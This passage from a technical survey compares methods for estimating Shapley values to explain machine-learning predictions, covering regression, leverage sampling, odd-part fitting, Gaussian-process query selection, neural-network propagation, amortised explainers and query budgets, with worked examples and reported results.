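If the sample contains only {a} and {a, b}, the regression gives 30, 10 and 20. Adalina's average of the same two queries gave 17.5, 25 and 17.5, which is further from the true values.

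The SHAP software library refines the method by querying every coalition of a given size when the budget allows, which avoids repeats, and by using paired sampling, which queries each sampled coalition along with its complement. The two results determine the coalition's total points as half of v(N) − v(∅) + v(S) − v(N∖S). The pair {a} and {b, c} gives (60 + 50 − 30)/2 = 40 for a. The pair {b} and {a, c} gives 10 for b, which leaves 10 for c. These four queries, plus those for the empty and full coalitions, are enough for exact values.

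### Sampling by leverage

KernelSHAP's choice of probabilities is a heuristic. Regression theory offers a more principled one, the leverage score, which measures how strongly one row of data can influence the fitted result. For a data matrix X with rows xᵣ, the score of row r is

$$\ell_r=x_r\,(X^\top X)^{+}\,x_r^\top$$

where the plus sign denotes a generalised inverse. Computing these scores would normally mean going through all 2ⁿ − 2 rows. Musco and Witter show in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that, once the constraint on the total is built into the regression, the score of a coalition of size s is proportional to 1 divided by the number of coalitions of that size.

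All coalition sizes have the same total leverage, so Leverage SHAP draws each size equally often. To compensate, the regression weights the squared error for a coalition of s of the n features by 1/(s(n − s)). With 100 features, KernelSHAP takes about 9.8% of its draws from single features and 0.4% from coalitions of 50, while Leverage SHAP takes 1% from each size.

With probability 1 − δ, Leverage SHAP's result has a weighted squared error, over all coalitions, of at most 1 + ε times the minimum. This takes a number of queries of order

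$$n\log\frac{n}{\delta}+\frac{n}{\epsilon\delta}$$

This guarantee on the regression's objective also limits the error in the Shapley values. With these weights, the objective exceeds its minimum by exactly the squared distance between the estimate and the Shapley values, divided by n. In the example, moving 5 points from c to a gives a squared distance of 50 and raises the objective by 50/3, from 66.7 to 83.3. The squared error of the estimate is therefore at most εn times the minimum objective. The same ε allows a larger error when an additive function fits the value function badly. If the value function is itself additive, the minimum is zero and the estimate is exact.

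In Musco and Witter's experiments, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP on average. The improvement was greatest when there were few queries relative to the number of features and when the queries were noisy. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues later proved guarantees for KernelSHAP too. With n features, solving either regression takes on the order of n² steps per query, which is usually much less computation than running the model.

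### Solving the regression in batches

*SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the regression to one small batch of coalitions at a time. Each new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and an update. A penalty on the size of the update keeps the calculation stable when a batch contains many duplicates. The algorithm stops when the largest standard error is small compared with the range of the estimates.

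They tested individual explanations on four data sets, with KernelSHAP as the reference:

| Data set | SIM-Shapley, seconds | KernelSHAP, seconds | Correlation of the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 8.48 | 12.62 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.52 | 3.11 | 0.98 |
| Bank marketing | 1.73 | 7.49 | 0.98 |
| Airbnb listings | 1.76 | 3.20 | 0.91 |

The time savings are real, but the correlations measure agreement with another estimate rather than accuracy. A correlation can also be high when the values are too close together. The penalty pushes the values closer together, and more batches don't remove this bias.

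Fan and colleagues also claim more than they prove. They state that the variance is at most (1 − t)² times that of KernelSHAP on a batch of the same size, but their proof shows only that it is at most of the same order. The stronger claim cannot hold for a small penalty, because with no penalty the update cancels the old estimate completely and each step returns KernelSHAP's answer for the latest batch.

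### A richer surrogate with a correction

An additive surrogate cannot represent interactions between features. We can instead train a more flexible model to predict v(S) from the set S of features that are present. If this model is a collection of trees, its Shapley values can be computed exactly with a tree algorithm. But trees rarely reproduce the value function perfectly, so using their Shapley values directly leaves an error that more queries may not remove.

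The additivity axiom provides a remedy. For any surrogate h,

$$\phi(v)=\phi(h)+\phi(v-h)$$

We compute the first term exactly and estimate the second by sampling coalitions and averaging the surrogate's errors on them, v(S) − h(S), with the same weights that subset sampling applies to v(S). If we fix h before drawing the sample, the expected value of the second estimate is φ(v − h), so the whole estimate is unbiased even if h approximates v poorly.

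This argument fails if we fit h to the same coalitions we use for the correction. A flexible model could match every sampled value, leaving no errors to correct even if it were badly wrong on other coalitions. Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the sample, fitting a surrogate on one part and correcting it on the other. We then swap the parts and average the results.

RegressionMSR, which Witter, Liu and Musco introduced in 2025, combines this correction with boosted trees. ("MSR" stands for maximum sample reuse, because each query contributes to every feature's estimate.) The benefit depends on how well the surrogate fits. In the running example, the mean squared errors after T correction queries are:

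| Surrogate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 12,600/T |
| 20 + 30a + 10b, which misses the interaction | 333/T |
| 20 + 100c, which credits only c | 13,933/T |

Using the last surrogate is worse than using none. Its correction is still right on average, but it averages errors that are larger than the original differences between coalitions.

The tests in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) show both effects. Correcting the trees reduced the mean squared error on all eight games, by factors of 1.4 to 12. But on a breast cancer data set with 30 features, RegressionMSR's error was still about nine times that of Leverage SHAP, which uses only an additive function.

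### The surrogate inside every estimator

A surrogate also determines the error of methods that do not fit one explicitly. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that many estimators have the same leading error term. For T independent draws, it is

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\mathrm{Var}\left[\gamma(S)\,(v(S)-h(S))\right]$$

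for each feature, where γ(S) is the coalition's weight in that feature's Shapley value divided by the probability of drawing it. The estimators differ in their sampling probabilities and in h. For unbiased KernelSHAP, h is zero. For ordinary KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP, it is the best weighted additive fit over all coalitions. Stratified averages imply a surrogate that follows the grouping of the samples. This helps to explain why the biased regression is usually more accurate than its unbiased version: it subtracts a much better guess.

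The large-sample formula is useful only if it becomes accurate well before 2ⁿ queries. Liu and colleagues prove that, for bounded value functions under mild conditions, about n log² n queries are enough for it to be accurate for Leverage SHAP, and n log⁴ n for KernelSHAP, ignoring constant factors. These are upper limits, so they don't prove that KernelSHAP needs more queries than Leverage SHAP.

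Given the formula, it makes sense to choose the surrogate and the sampling probabilities together. EASE, which Liu and colleagues base on the formula, uses 20% of its budget for a pilot sample. It alternates between fitting a surrogate and shifting probability towards the coalition sizes where large weighted errors remain, then draws a second sample and applies the cross-fitted correction. The surrogate minimises the weighted error in the formula rather than the plain prediction error, because a mistake on a heavily weighted coalition harms the estimate more.

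The first tests of EASE used artificial games with 40 players and up to 4,000 queries per player, and gave EASE the same type of surrogate as each competitor. EASE had a lower error than RegressionMSR at every budget when single players and pairs accounted for a quarter of the variance in the games' coefficients. Its advantage shrank as that share rose to three quarters, because the simple surrogate then left less error for better sampling to correct.

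They also tested the methods on six real games with 16 to 101 players, using up to 200 queries per player. The version of EASE with a nearly additive surrogate had the lowest error over most of the budget range. Its advantage was largest on an image classifier with 16 patches and on two games that measure the value of training data from the 50 US states. RegressionMSR's error was nearly as low on three tabular feature-attribution games. In the three games they timed, the queries took most of the running time, rather than the fitting. They did not compare EASE with OddSHAP, the method that Fumagalli and colleagues propose.

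### Fitting only the odd part

Any value function is the sum of an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite signs for the two:

$$v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(N\setminus S)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}{2}$$

The even part has no effect on the Shapley values. Let S be a coalition without feature i, and let T contain every feature outside S except i. Adding i to S gives the complement of T, and adding i to T gives the complement of S. In an even game, the two marginal contributions are therefore equal and opposite, and they cancel because they have the same Shapley weight.

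The running example splits as follows:

| Pair | Even part of both | Odd part of the first | Odd part of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| none; a, b, c | 50 | −30 | 30 |
| a; b, c | 40 | 10 | −10 |
| b; a, c | 50 | −20 | 20 |
| c; a, b | 40 | −20 | 20 |

The odd part is exactly −30 + 40a + 10b + 10c. It is additive even though the full score is not, and its coefficients are the Shapley values.

Fumagalli and colleagues use this split into odd and even parts to explain why paired sampling works. With pairs and symmetric weights, the regression separates into one fit for each part, and only the odd fit affects the estimated Shapley values. KernelSHAP with pairs therefore gives the same values as a regression that includes every two-feature interaction. More generally, a polynomial with all interactions up to an odd order k gives the same values as one with all interactions up to order k + 1.

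Larger interactions still matter, and a regression that includes them can recover the Shapley values exactly once it covers all coalitions. But including them makes the regression slow to solve. The time grows with the square of the number of terms, and 101 features have 166,650 three-feature interactions alone.

OddSHAP reduces the problem by using functions that are each entirely odd or entirely even. For a set of features T, the Fourier function

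$$\chi_T(S)=(-1)^{|S\cap T|}$$

is 1 if the coalition contains an even number of the features in T and −1 otherwise. It is an odd function exactly when T has an odd number of features. In this form, the running example is

$$45-20\chi_a-5\chi_b-5\chi_c+5\chi_{ac}$$

The last term is even, so we can discard it. We divide each remaining coefficient by the size of its set, multiply by −2, and add the result to the Shapley value of each feature in the set. The Shapley values are then 40, 10 and 10.

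The algorithm queries coalitions in pairs, fits boosted trees to find the largest odd interactions, and then runs a regression on those interactions and the single features. By default it uses about one term for every ten queries. If there are fewer than ten queries per feature, it returns the trees' Shapley values without correction.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared the methods on 30 predictions for each of eight games, including a text classifier (DistilBERT) and an image classifier (ViT). The last three columns show each competitor's mean squared error as a multiple of OddSHAP's:

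| Game | Features | Queries | OddSHAP's error | Random orders | Leverage SHAP | RegressionMSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 14 | 1,440 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 13 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Real estate | 15 | 1,722 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,400 | 670 | 25 |
| ViT | 16 | 1,705 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 2,281 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 26 | 7.6 | 71 |
| Synthetic, IL60 | 60 | 5,521 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 81 | 16 | 6.1 |
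| Synthetic, CG60 | 60 | 5,521 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 23 | 4.0 | 12 |
| Health survey (NHANES) | 79 | 5,864 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 60 | 11 | 4.1 |
| Crime | 101 | 11,126 | 0.13 | 21 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

OddSHAP did best on the six tabular games, all of which explain boosted trees, but RegressionMSR was slightly better on the two neural networks. Selecting more interactions helped until the regression began to overfit. With 10,000 queries and about 1,000 terms, OddSHAP's error was at most a sixth of Leverage SHAP's on every game reported.

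If the final regression has one term for every ten queries, its running time grows with the cube of the number of queries. It takes about five billion basic operations with 10,000 queries and about 40 billion with 20,000. Fumagalli and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of interactions when using many queries.

### Reusing one Fourier representation

In *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*, Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2025) apply the Fourier form to the model itself. They approximate the model with a small number of Fourier terms, since most of the variation in real predictors tends to lie in a few simple terms. The representation is exact for trees. They then compute Shapley values from the Fourier coefficients with a closed formula, a sum that is easy to divide among processors.

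One such approximation of the model works for every prediction, so the fitting time per explanation falls as the number of explanations rises. The formula adds no error, but for a black-box model the Shapley values are only as accurate as the approximation.

That accuracy was poor in Fumagalli and colleagues' test. At the budgets in the table above, the Fourier method's mean squared error was 6 to 700 times that of random orders. This suggests that a sparse representation needs a much larger initial budget, or a correction, before its values are reliable. The test treated each prediction as a separate game, so it doesn't measure the savings from reuse.

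### Choosing each query from the earlier ones

All the methods so far treat coalitions of the same size alike when sampling, except to avoid repeats. If only a few features interact, concentrating on coalitions that separate those features would be better. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) does this with a Gaussian process, a surrogate that gives a prediction and its uncertainty for every coalition.

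The process assumes that similar coalitions have similar values. The correlation between two coalitions is the product of the factors βⱼ for each feature j on which they differ. If βₐ is 0.5 and β_b is 0.95, then querying {a} leaves little uncertainty about {a, b}, which differs from it only in b, but more about the empty coalition, which differs from it only in a. The algorithm learns these factors from the queries so far.

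Shapley values are weighted sums of coalition values, so the Gaussian process also gives a joint distribution for the Shapley values, and its mean is the estimate. ShaplEIG calculates how much querying each candidate coalition is expected to reduce the joint uncertainty about all the Shapley values (the expected information gain), and queries the coalition with the largest gain. For fixed factors βⱼ, this gain depends on which coalitions the algorithm has queried, not on their values, so those values affect later choices only through updates to the factors.

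Rundel and colleagues tested ShaplEIG on 15 games with 8 to 101 players and at most 512 queries. Many of the games required retraining a model for each query. ShaplEIG had the lowest error overall, and competitors did better only over short ranges of the budget. The same Gaussian process with leverage sampling was sometimes almost as accurate, so part of the gain comes from the Gaussian process rather than the choice of queries. Choosing the coalition with the most uncertain value often did worse than choosing at random, because that value may have little bearing on the Shapley values.

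Updating the factors took up to 2 minutes per step in games with up to 16 players, and up to 25 minutes in larger games. This is acceptable if each query requires an hour of training, but not if it requires only an ordinary prediction.

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) removes most of this computation by fitting the Gaussian process to the odd part alone and choosing coalitions in pairs. Given the same factors and pairs, this produces exactly the same distribution of Shapley values from half as many data points and makes the main matrix calculation up to eight times faster. The algorithm updates the factors only when the number of queries reaches a power of two and reuses earlier calculations in between.

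In tests with up to 2,048 queries, ShapleyOG took 233 to 1,634 times less computation than ShaplEIG, not counting the queries. Its error ranged from 0.53 to 1.48 times ShaplEIG's, with a geometric mean of 1.03. On the crime data, that computation took less than a minute instead of 18 hours.

The main comparison covered 15 games with 13 to 111 features and budgets of 256 to 8,192 queries. ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget and sometimes matched OddSHAP's accuracy with about half as many queries. On all five games with more than 60 features, it came first in every run, or nearly every run, with an average rank that rounds to 1.0. Its weaker results were all on games with at most 20 features. For example, it ranked about third on average on a forest fire data set with 13 features.

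### When a surrogate repays its cost

Fitting a surrogate saves time if the fitting takes less time than the queries it avoids. ShapleyOG's own calculations take about a minute for 2,048 queries on the larger games. If a simpler method needs twice as many queries for the same accuracy, the extra 2,048 take 20 seconds at 0.01 seconds each, but over three minutes at 0.1 seconds. Measured total times fit this estimate. OddSHAP was faster at 0.01 seconds per query, and ShapleyOG was more accurate for the same total time at 0.1 seconds or more per query. At 8,192 queries, ShapleyOG's calculations take around a quarter of an hour on the larger games, so the surrogate is harder to justify when the query budget is large.

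With few features, fitting takes less computation and the regression can include more of the interactions. With 14 features, a regression on each feature and every group of three has 378 terms, which takes about 3,800 queries at ten per term. With 101 features, it would take nearly 1.7 million queries, so we have to guess which interactions matter. But a small game may not need a surrogate. Thirteen features form only 8,192 coalitions, and at 0.1 seconds each we can query all of them in 14 minutes and get exact Shapley values.

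Low-order structure matters however many features a model has. Fumagalli and colleagues also tested a fixed design that treats all interactions of five or more features as zero. On the breast cancer trees, its error was about a seventh of OddSHAP's. On the image classifier, where interactions of that size remained active, it was about 40 times as large. Paired Leverage SHAP is a sensible first choice for an unfamiliar model with fast queries, because it needs little fitting and doesn't depend on guessing the interactions correctly. OddSHAP becomes attractive when the budget is well above ten queries per feature, and adaptive selection when each query takes a tenth of a second or more.

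## Explaining neural networks and long inputs

An image may have hundreds of pixels and a document thousands of words, and each query runs a large network. Adding the pixels of a 784-pixel image in one random order takes 783 new runs, so 100 orders take about 78,000 runs to explain one prediction. We can avoid much of this work by using the structure of the network or the input, or by training a second network to output the Shapley values. All three methods introduce errors that more queries for the explained input don't remove.

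### Passing contributions backwards

A typical unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and applies a nonlinear function g to the sum. The most common choice of g is ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. DeepSHAP runs the network on the input x being explained and on a reference input r, records every unit's value in both runs, and then works backwards from the output.

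Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, derive its simplest rule, called Rescale, which comes from an earlier method, DeepLIFT. If a unit's weighted sum is h(x) for the explained input and h(r) for the reference, input i with weight wᵢ receives

$$\phi_i=\frac{g(h(x))-g(h(r))}{h(x)-h(r)}\;w_i\,(x_i-r_i)$$

The fraction is the average slope of g between the two sums. In a deeper network, DeepSHAP multiplies these slopes from layer to layer, just as the chain rule multiplies derivatives. The values are exact if every unit is linear, because the slopes are then the same for every coalition.

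The Rescale rule can give attributions that differ from the Shapley values. One example is a unit that returns the larger of two inputs, computed as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If the explained input is (3, 2) and the reference is (0, 0), the output is 3 with x₁ alone, 2 with x₂ alone and 3 with both, so the Shapley values are 2 and 1. Under Rescale, the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1. Input x₁ therefore gets 3, while x₂ gets 2 from the direct term and −2 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, even though x₂ alone produces an output of 2.

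The RevealCancel rule, which takes more computation, treats the positive and negative parts of the sum as two players and computes their exact Shapley values. In this example the parts are +3 and −2, with Shapley values of 2 and −1. Input x₁ then gets 2 and x₂ gets 2 − 1 = 1, both correct. But the rule cannot separate two inputs whose contributions to the sum have the same sign. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) at (3, 1) returns 1 only when both inputs are present, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2, but both rules give 3/4 to x₁ and 1/4 to x₂.

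*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) points out that Shapley values don't generally obey a chain rule, so combining exact values for every layer can give wrong values for the network. DeepLIFT can also give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function, such as the maximum of two inputs. In one example, Lundberg and Lee's exact method for a unit that takes the maximum directly attributes 2 and 1 to the inputs, while DeepLIFT's Rescale rule attributes 3 and 0 when the maximum is computed with ReLUs.

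The original DeepSHAP used the average input as its only reference. The 2019 version estimates marginal Shapley values by repeating the calculation for each input in a background sample and averaging the results. Chen, Lundberg and Lee tested this on a classifier of small colour photographs. With an all-black reference, dark pixels received little credit because they hardly differed from it. Using 1,000 random training images as references solved the problem. The number of passes grows with the number of references.

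The backward calculation also works for chains of different models. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) gives the example of a bank whose loan model uses a credit score from another company's model. Each institution can pass contributions back through its own model without sharing it, whereas a sampling method would need access to the whole chain.

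### Passing distributions forwards

Ancona and colleagues propose Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, or DASP, which estimates the average output for each coalition size without sampling coalitions. It uses a reference of all zeros. For one unit in the first layer, let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the n products wᵢxᵢ. If we keep k randomly chosen features, the unit's sum has

$$\text{mean } k\mu,\qquad \text{variance } k\sigma^2\,\frac{n-k}{n-1}$$

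before adding any constant. DASP treats this sum as normally distributed and passes its mean and variance through the remaining layers, using known formulas for operations such as ReLU. The mean at the output estimates the average value of coalitions of size k. DASP does this with and without feature i, takes the difference, and averages over k.

For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3), this gives the correct Shapley value of 1/2 for each input. Each input has only one other feature to combine with, so the coalition size determines whether that feature is present.

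The algorithm makes two passes for each feature and coalition size, or 2n² passes for n features. With 18 features, that is 648 passes, compared with 262,144 possible coalitions. An image with 784 pixels would require about 1.2 million passes, so Ancona and colleagues use only K evenly spaced sizes, which reduces the total to 2Kn, or 15,680 passes for ten sizes. Each pass takes roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary one because it carries both a mean and a variance.

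As the survey by Chen and colleagues notes, DASP assumes that the inputs to each layer are independent, which is false beyond the first layer. Suppose two units always have the same value, with variance 1. Their difference is always 0, but DASP assigns it a variance of 2, so a ReLU applied to that difference has an estimated mean of 0.56 instead of 0.

Ancona and colleagues tested DASP on a model of Parkinson's symptoms with 18 features, a classifier of DNA sequences 200 letters long, and a classifier of handwritten digits with 784 pixels. They computed exact Shapley values for the first and estimated them with long sampling runs for the other two. DASP was more accurate than the backward methods on all three, and sampling needed many more network runs to match it. For a network with a few hundred inputs, DASP is a reasonable compromise if it supports all the network's layers. DeepSHAP is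 more practical when there is time for only a few passes through the network.

### Using only nearby words or pixels

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, use the order of words in a text or the positions of pixels in an image. L-Shapley calculates a word's Shapley value in a smaller game that contains only the words within k places of it, with all other words removed. A text of d words takes about 4ᵏd model runs. For 100 words, that is 400 runs with one neighbour on each side, 1,600 with two and 102,400 with five. The number of runs grows linearly with the length of the text only if k stays fixed.

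C-Shapley considers only unbroken phrases that contain the word. One example in the paper is a film review that begins "It is not heartwarming or entertaining". To score "not", C-Shapley includes "not heartwarming" but skips "It not heartwarming", which rarely occurs in real text. For a phrase U of |U| words, the weight of the word's marginal contribution is

$$\frac{2}{|U|\,(|U|+1)\,(|U|+2)}$$

This is the chance that, in a random order, the word joins after the rest of the phrase but before the words on either side of it. The method takes on the order of k²d runs, which allows larger neighbourhoods.

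The error bounds apply when the value function is the expected log-probability of the model's output, given the words that are present. The L-Shapley bound requires each word to be nearly independent of distant words, given any selection of its neighbours, whether or not the model's output is also known. If the remaining dependence is at most ε, the expected error of L-Shapley is at most 4ε. C-Shapley needs a similar condition for the words outside each phrase, and its bound is 6ε.

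This condition is strong because "any selection" includes the empty one, so the word must be nearly independent of distant words even when we know none of its neighbours. It isn't enough for the neighbours to carry all the information that links the word to distant ones.

Independent words can also become dependent once we know the model's output. Suppose two distant yes/no words are independent, each "yes" half the time, and the output depends on whether exactly one is "yes". Given the output, either word reveals the other. The value in bits is −1 with neither word or only one, and 0 with both, so each word has a Shapley value of 1/2. L-Shapley gives both words 0 unless its neighbourhood covers the distance between them. Real text has similar cases, such as a "not" that reverses the meaning of a word much later in the sentence.

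The experiments show this weakness. With four model runs per word, L-Shapley did best on a simple network that classified film reviews, but poorly on a recurrent network that sorted questions by topic. Chen, Song and colleagues suggest that the recurrent network used longer phrases than L-Shapley's three-word neighbourhoods could cover. C-Shapley, which covered phrases of up to four words, did best on the recurrent network by a large margin. These tests removed the highest-ranked words and measured how far the prediction fell, so they assessed how well each method ranked the words, not how accurately it estimated their Shapley values.

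### Training a network to explain

The regression in the previous section finds one set of Shapley values by minimising a squared error over coalitions. FastSHAP, which Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) introduce in *FastSHAP*, replaces those numbers with the output of a neural network, the explainer, and minimises the same error over many inputs at once. If the explainer with parameters θ gives feature i the value φᵢ(x; θ), its training loss is

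$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(v_x(S)-v_x(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x;\theta)\Big)^2\Big]$$

where x is a random training input and S is a coalition drawn with KernelSHAP's probabilities. For a classifier, the loss also averages over the classes. To make the values add up to the right total, FastSHAP can divide any shortfall equally among the features.

Each training step uses only coalition values, so the true Shapley values aren't needed. As in the previous section's regression, when the explainer's values have the right total, their average loss exceeds the minimum by a fixed multiple of their squared distance from the true Shapley values. Minimising the loss therefore moves the explainer towards the true values. The minimum is rarely zero, and even a perfect explainer would have a loss of 66.7 on the running example. A high loss can result from a poor explainer or from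 strong interactions in the game, so we have to check accuracy separately.

Jethani and colleagues did this on four tabular data sets with 12 to 96 features, using KernelSHAP run to convergence as the reference. On the census, news and bankruptcy data, other methods needed this many model runs per prediction to match FastSHAP's single pass:

| Method | Model runs to match FastSHAP |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200 to 2,000 |
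| KernelSHAP with paired sampling | 250 to 1,000 |
| Random orders | 300 to 1,000 |
| Random orders with their reverses | 200 to 500 |

With more model queries, the sampling methods become more accurate than FastSHAP. FastSHAP's output can still be useful as an additive surrogate, because the sampled correction from the previous section removes its bias, though this requires extra queries.

The FastSHAP paper also trains the method on two image data sets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, dividing each image into 196 patches. True Shapley values were infeasible to compute, so the paper measures how quickly a classifier's accuracy falls as the patches with the highest values are removed, and how quickly it rises as those patches are added to an empty image. FastSHAP did best on the removal test, but KernelSHAP did better on the addition test when both methods used the conditional rule.

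### When training pays for itself

Training pays for itself once the time saved on explanations exceeds the training time:

$$\text{number of explanations}=\frac{\text{extra training time}}{\text{time saved per explanation}}$$

On CIFAR-10, FastSHAP took 694 minutes to train and then explained 1,000 images in about 2.4 seconds. KernelSHAP with a single reference input took 454 minutes for 1,000 images. Each explanation by FastSHAP therefore saves about 0.454 minutes, and training pays for itself after about 1,530 images. The same calculation with the other reported times gives:

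| FastSHAP compared with | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, single reference | 1,530 images | 135 images |
| KernelSHAP, conditional rule | 720 images | 125 images |
| DeepSHAP | 130,000 images | 24,500 images |

The second row subtracts the time KernelSHAP needs to train its own model of the conditional rule. The figures in the first two rows depend on how many queries KernelSHAP uses. If a tenth of the queries gave enough accuracy, the explainer would have to process about ten times as many images to make up for its training time. That count starts again whenever someone retrains the classifier, because the explainer has learned the old classifier's Shapley values.

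### Learning from noisy values

FastSHAP needs its own loss function. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) shows that ordinary regression on noisy estimates of Shapley values also works, as long as the estimates are unbiased. The noise then raises the loss but doesn't change which prediction minimizes it. In the running example, a single random order gives feature a either 30 or 50 points with equal probability. The prediction with the smallest mean squared error is their average, 40, which is the Shapley value.

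Earlier papers on methods of this kind recommended exact or high-quality targets, which take far longer to compute than noisy ones. With noisy targets, the same amount of computation covers many more inputs. An explainer reproduces any bias in its targets, so unbiased KernelSHAP has an advantage here over the original KernelSHAP, even though the original is more accurate for a single explanation.

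*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) removes the separate explainer. Its model, ViaSHAP, computes a value for each feature and adds the values up to make its prediction. During training, it also learns to make the values of a random subset of features add up to the prediction from that subset alone. The sum of all the values always matches the prediction, but this doesn't guarantee correct Shapley values, since 50, 5 and 5 add up to 60, and so do 40, 10 and 10. The accuracy of the values depends on how well the model has learned to make them add up correctly for subsets.

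Shapley Explanation Networks, described in the survey by Chen and colleagues, instead restrict each hidden unit to a few inputs, typically two to four, so computing exact values for one unit takes only a few evaluations. A network with one hidden layer has exact Shapley values for a single reference input but predicts less accurately than deeper networks. With several layers, the values are approximate, for the same reason as in DeepSHAP. Both approaches require replacing the original model, so they cannot explain one that is already in use.

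### Words, sentences and documents as features

To explain a language model's answer, we have to divide the prompt into features and turn the answer into a number. The features can be words, sentences or whole documents, and the number can be the log-probability that the model assigns to its original answer. A query removes some features, or replaces them with a masking symbol, and measures that log-probability again.

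Grouping words into larger features, such as sentences or documents, makes the game much smaller. If a prompt contains ten retrieved documents, 1,024 queries give exact Shapley values for the documents, however long they are. However, grouping can change how credit is divided. Suppose that three words add 30 points only when all of them are present. As separate features, they get 10 points each. If the features are sentences instead, and two of the words are in one sentence and the third is in another, each sentence gets 15 points, even though the two words in the first sentence would get 20 points in total as separate features.

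### Sparse interactions in long prompts

For prompts with hundreds of features, *SPEX* (2025) assumes that only a small number of interactions matter. It writes the value function in the Fourier form that the previous section used for surrogates, then uses a sparse Fourier transform to search for the few large terms.

We can see the idea in the running example, whose Fourier form is

$$45-20\chi_a-5\chi_b-5\chi_c+5\chi_{ac}$$

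Suppose we query only the four coalitions in which b and c are both present or both absent. Features b and c then look like one feature, so their terms merge. The four values give a constant term of 45 and coefficients of −20 for a, −10 for the merged feature, and 5 for a together with the merged feature. The 5 could belong to {a, b} or {a, c}.

Now we query the four coalitions that contain exactly one of b and c. This reverses the sign of every term that contains c but not b. The 5 becomes −5, so it belongs to {a, c}. The −10 becomes 0, so it was the sum of two terms of −5 each.

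These two rounds use all eight coalitions, so they save no queries in this example. With a thousand features and few large terms, most merged groups contain at most one large term, and further rounds that reverse other features identify it. The number of queries then depends mainly on the number of large terms, not on the number of coalitions.

SPEX adapts a 2014 algorithm that, unmodified, failed on all the problems in the SPEX paper, and SPEX has no theoretical analysis. One reason for using the Fourier form is that each coefficient is an average over coalition values, so small errors in those values cause only small errors in the coefficient. The interactions that Štrumbelj and Kononenko use instead add and subtract 2ᵏ values for a group of k features. If the errors are independent, the typical error for five features is 5.7 times that of a single query.

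*ProxySPEX* (2025) describes SPEX as the first robust method for finding interactions among about 1,000 features. The paper's method fits boosted trees to a language model's outputs on masked prompts and takes the large interactions from the trees. In tests on four data sets, it needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX. It also reconstructed the outputs on masked prompts about 20% more accurately than methods that score each feature separately.

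Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily make Shapley values more accurate. Two-feature terms in the Fourier form don't affect these values, as the previous section explained, so finding interactions helps only when groups of three or more features matter.

Even then the gain can be modest, as it was on Fumagalli and colleagues' text classifier. That test had only 14 features, though, and long prompts might benefit more. For a prompt of a few hundred sentences, paired regression is still the simpler way to get Shapley values. SPEX and ProxySPEX are more useful for finding sentences that affect the answer only in combination, such as two sentences whose facts the model must combine.

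## Setting a budget and measuring the error

For any method that queries a model, the cost is a product of three numbers:

$$\text{model runs}=\text{queries per explanation}\times\text{background rows}\times\text{explained inputs}$$

For a model with 50 features, a budget of 1,000 queries per feature comes to 50,000 queries per explanation. With 100 background rows, each explanation takes 5 million model runs, so 1,000 explanations take 5 billion. At a million runs per second, that takes about 83 minutes.

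Real models are often slower. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained predictions for 9,000 credit applicants, using 1,024 queries per applicant and 100 background rows. This required about 922 million model runs and took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

### What a guarantee would require

The query bound in *Adalina* asks for far more than 50,000 queries. Suppose the model outputs a probability, so C, the limit on the coalition values, is 1, and we want the error of the whole list of values to stay below 0.1 with 95% probability. For 50 features D* is 7.44, and the bound becomes

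$$T=\frac{4\times 50\times 7.44\times 1^2}{0.1^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{0.05}\approx 549{,}000$$

With 100 background rows, that is 55 million model runs for one explanation.

This figure is conservative partly because it allows for a game in which every coalition value is as far from zero as C permits. Subtracting 1/2 from every probability halves C without changing the Shapley values, which cuts the requirement to 137,000 queries. The inequality behind the bound is also loose. Even with C = 1, Adalina's formula for the mean squared error gives a root-mean-square error below 0.1 with 37,000 queries. If the 50 errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, about 50,000 queries would be enough for 95% probability.

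Averaging over the background also doesn't tighten the bound. The bound still holds if each query uses one randomly drawn row instead of all 100, so 549,000 model runs, plus those needed for the starting level, would satisfy it. Averaging over more rows makes each query less noisy, but it isn't always the best use of model runs.

A limit of 0.1 on the Euclidean error of the whole list only loosely limits the error for any one feature. Spread evenly over 50 features, it allows an error of 0.014 each. But nearly all of the error could fall on one feature, and the difference between two features could be wrong by as much as 0.14. For comparison, if 50 features equally share a rise in the prediction from 0 to 1, each gets 0.02. The guarantee is good enough to identify a few dominant features but not to rank the rest.

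### Measuring the error on the model itself

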